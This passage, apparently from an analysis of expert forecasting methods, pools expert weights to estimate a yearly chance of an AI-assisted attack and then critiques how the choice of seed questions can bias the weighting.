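- 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 for attempts per year, which gives 0.24.
- 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 for success without AI, which gives 1.7%.
- 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 for the uplift ratio, which gives 2.9.

Multiplying these together gives a yearly chance of about 1.2%, half the 2.4% from a single set of weights. Pooling each component separately again reduces the evaluator's influence. It works only if the experts define an attempt the same way.

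However the organiser divides the seed questions, the weights are useful only if skill on those questions carries over to judging attacks. The 2022 tournament found no link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk, and it had far more questions than an uplift panel is likely to have. The choice of seeds also favours some experts. Ten questions about benchmarks would probably help the AI evaluator, and ten about past attacks would help the threat analyst. Someone who wanted a particular answer could therefore get it by choosing the seeds, and the weights would still look objective.
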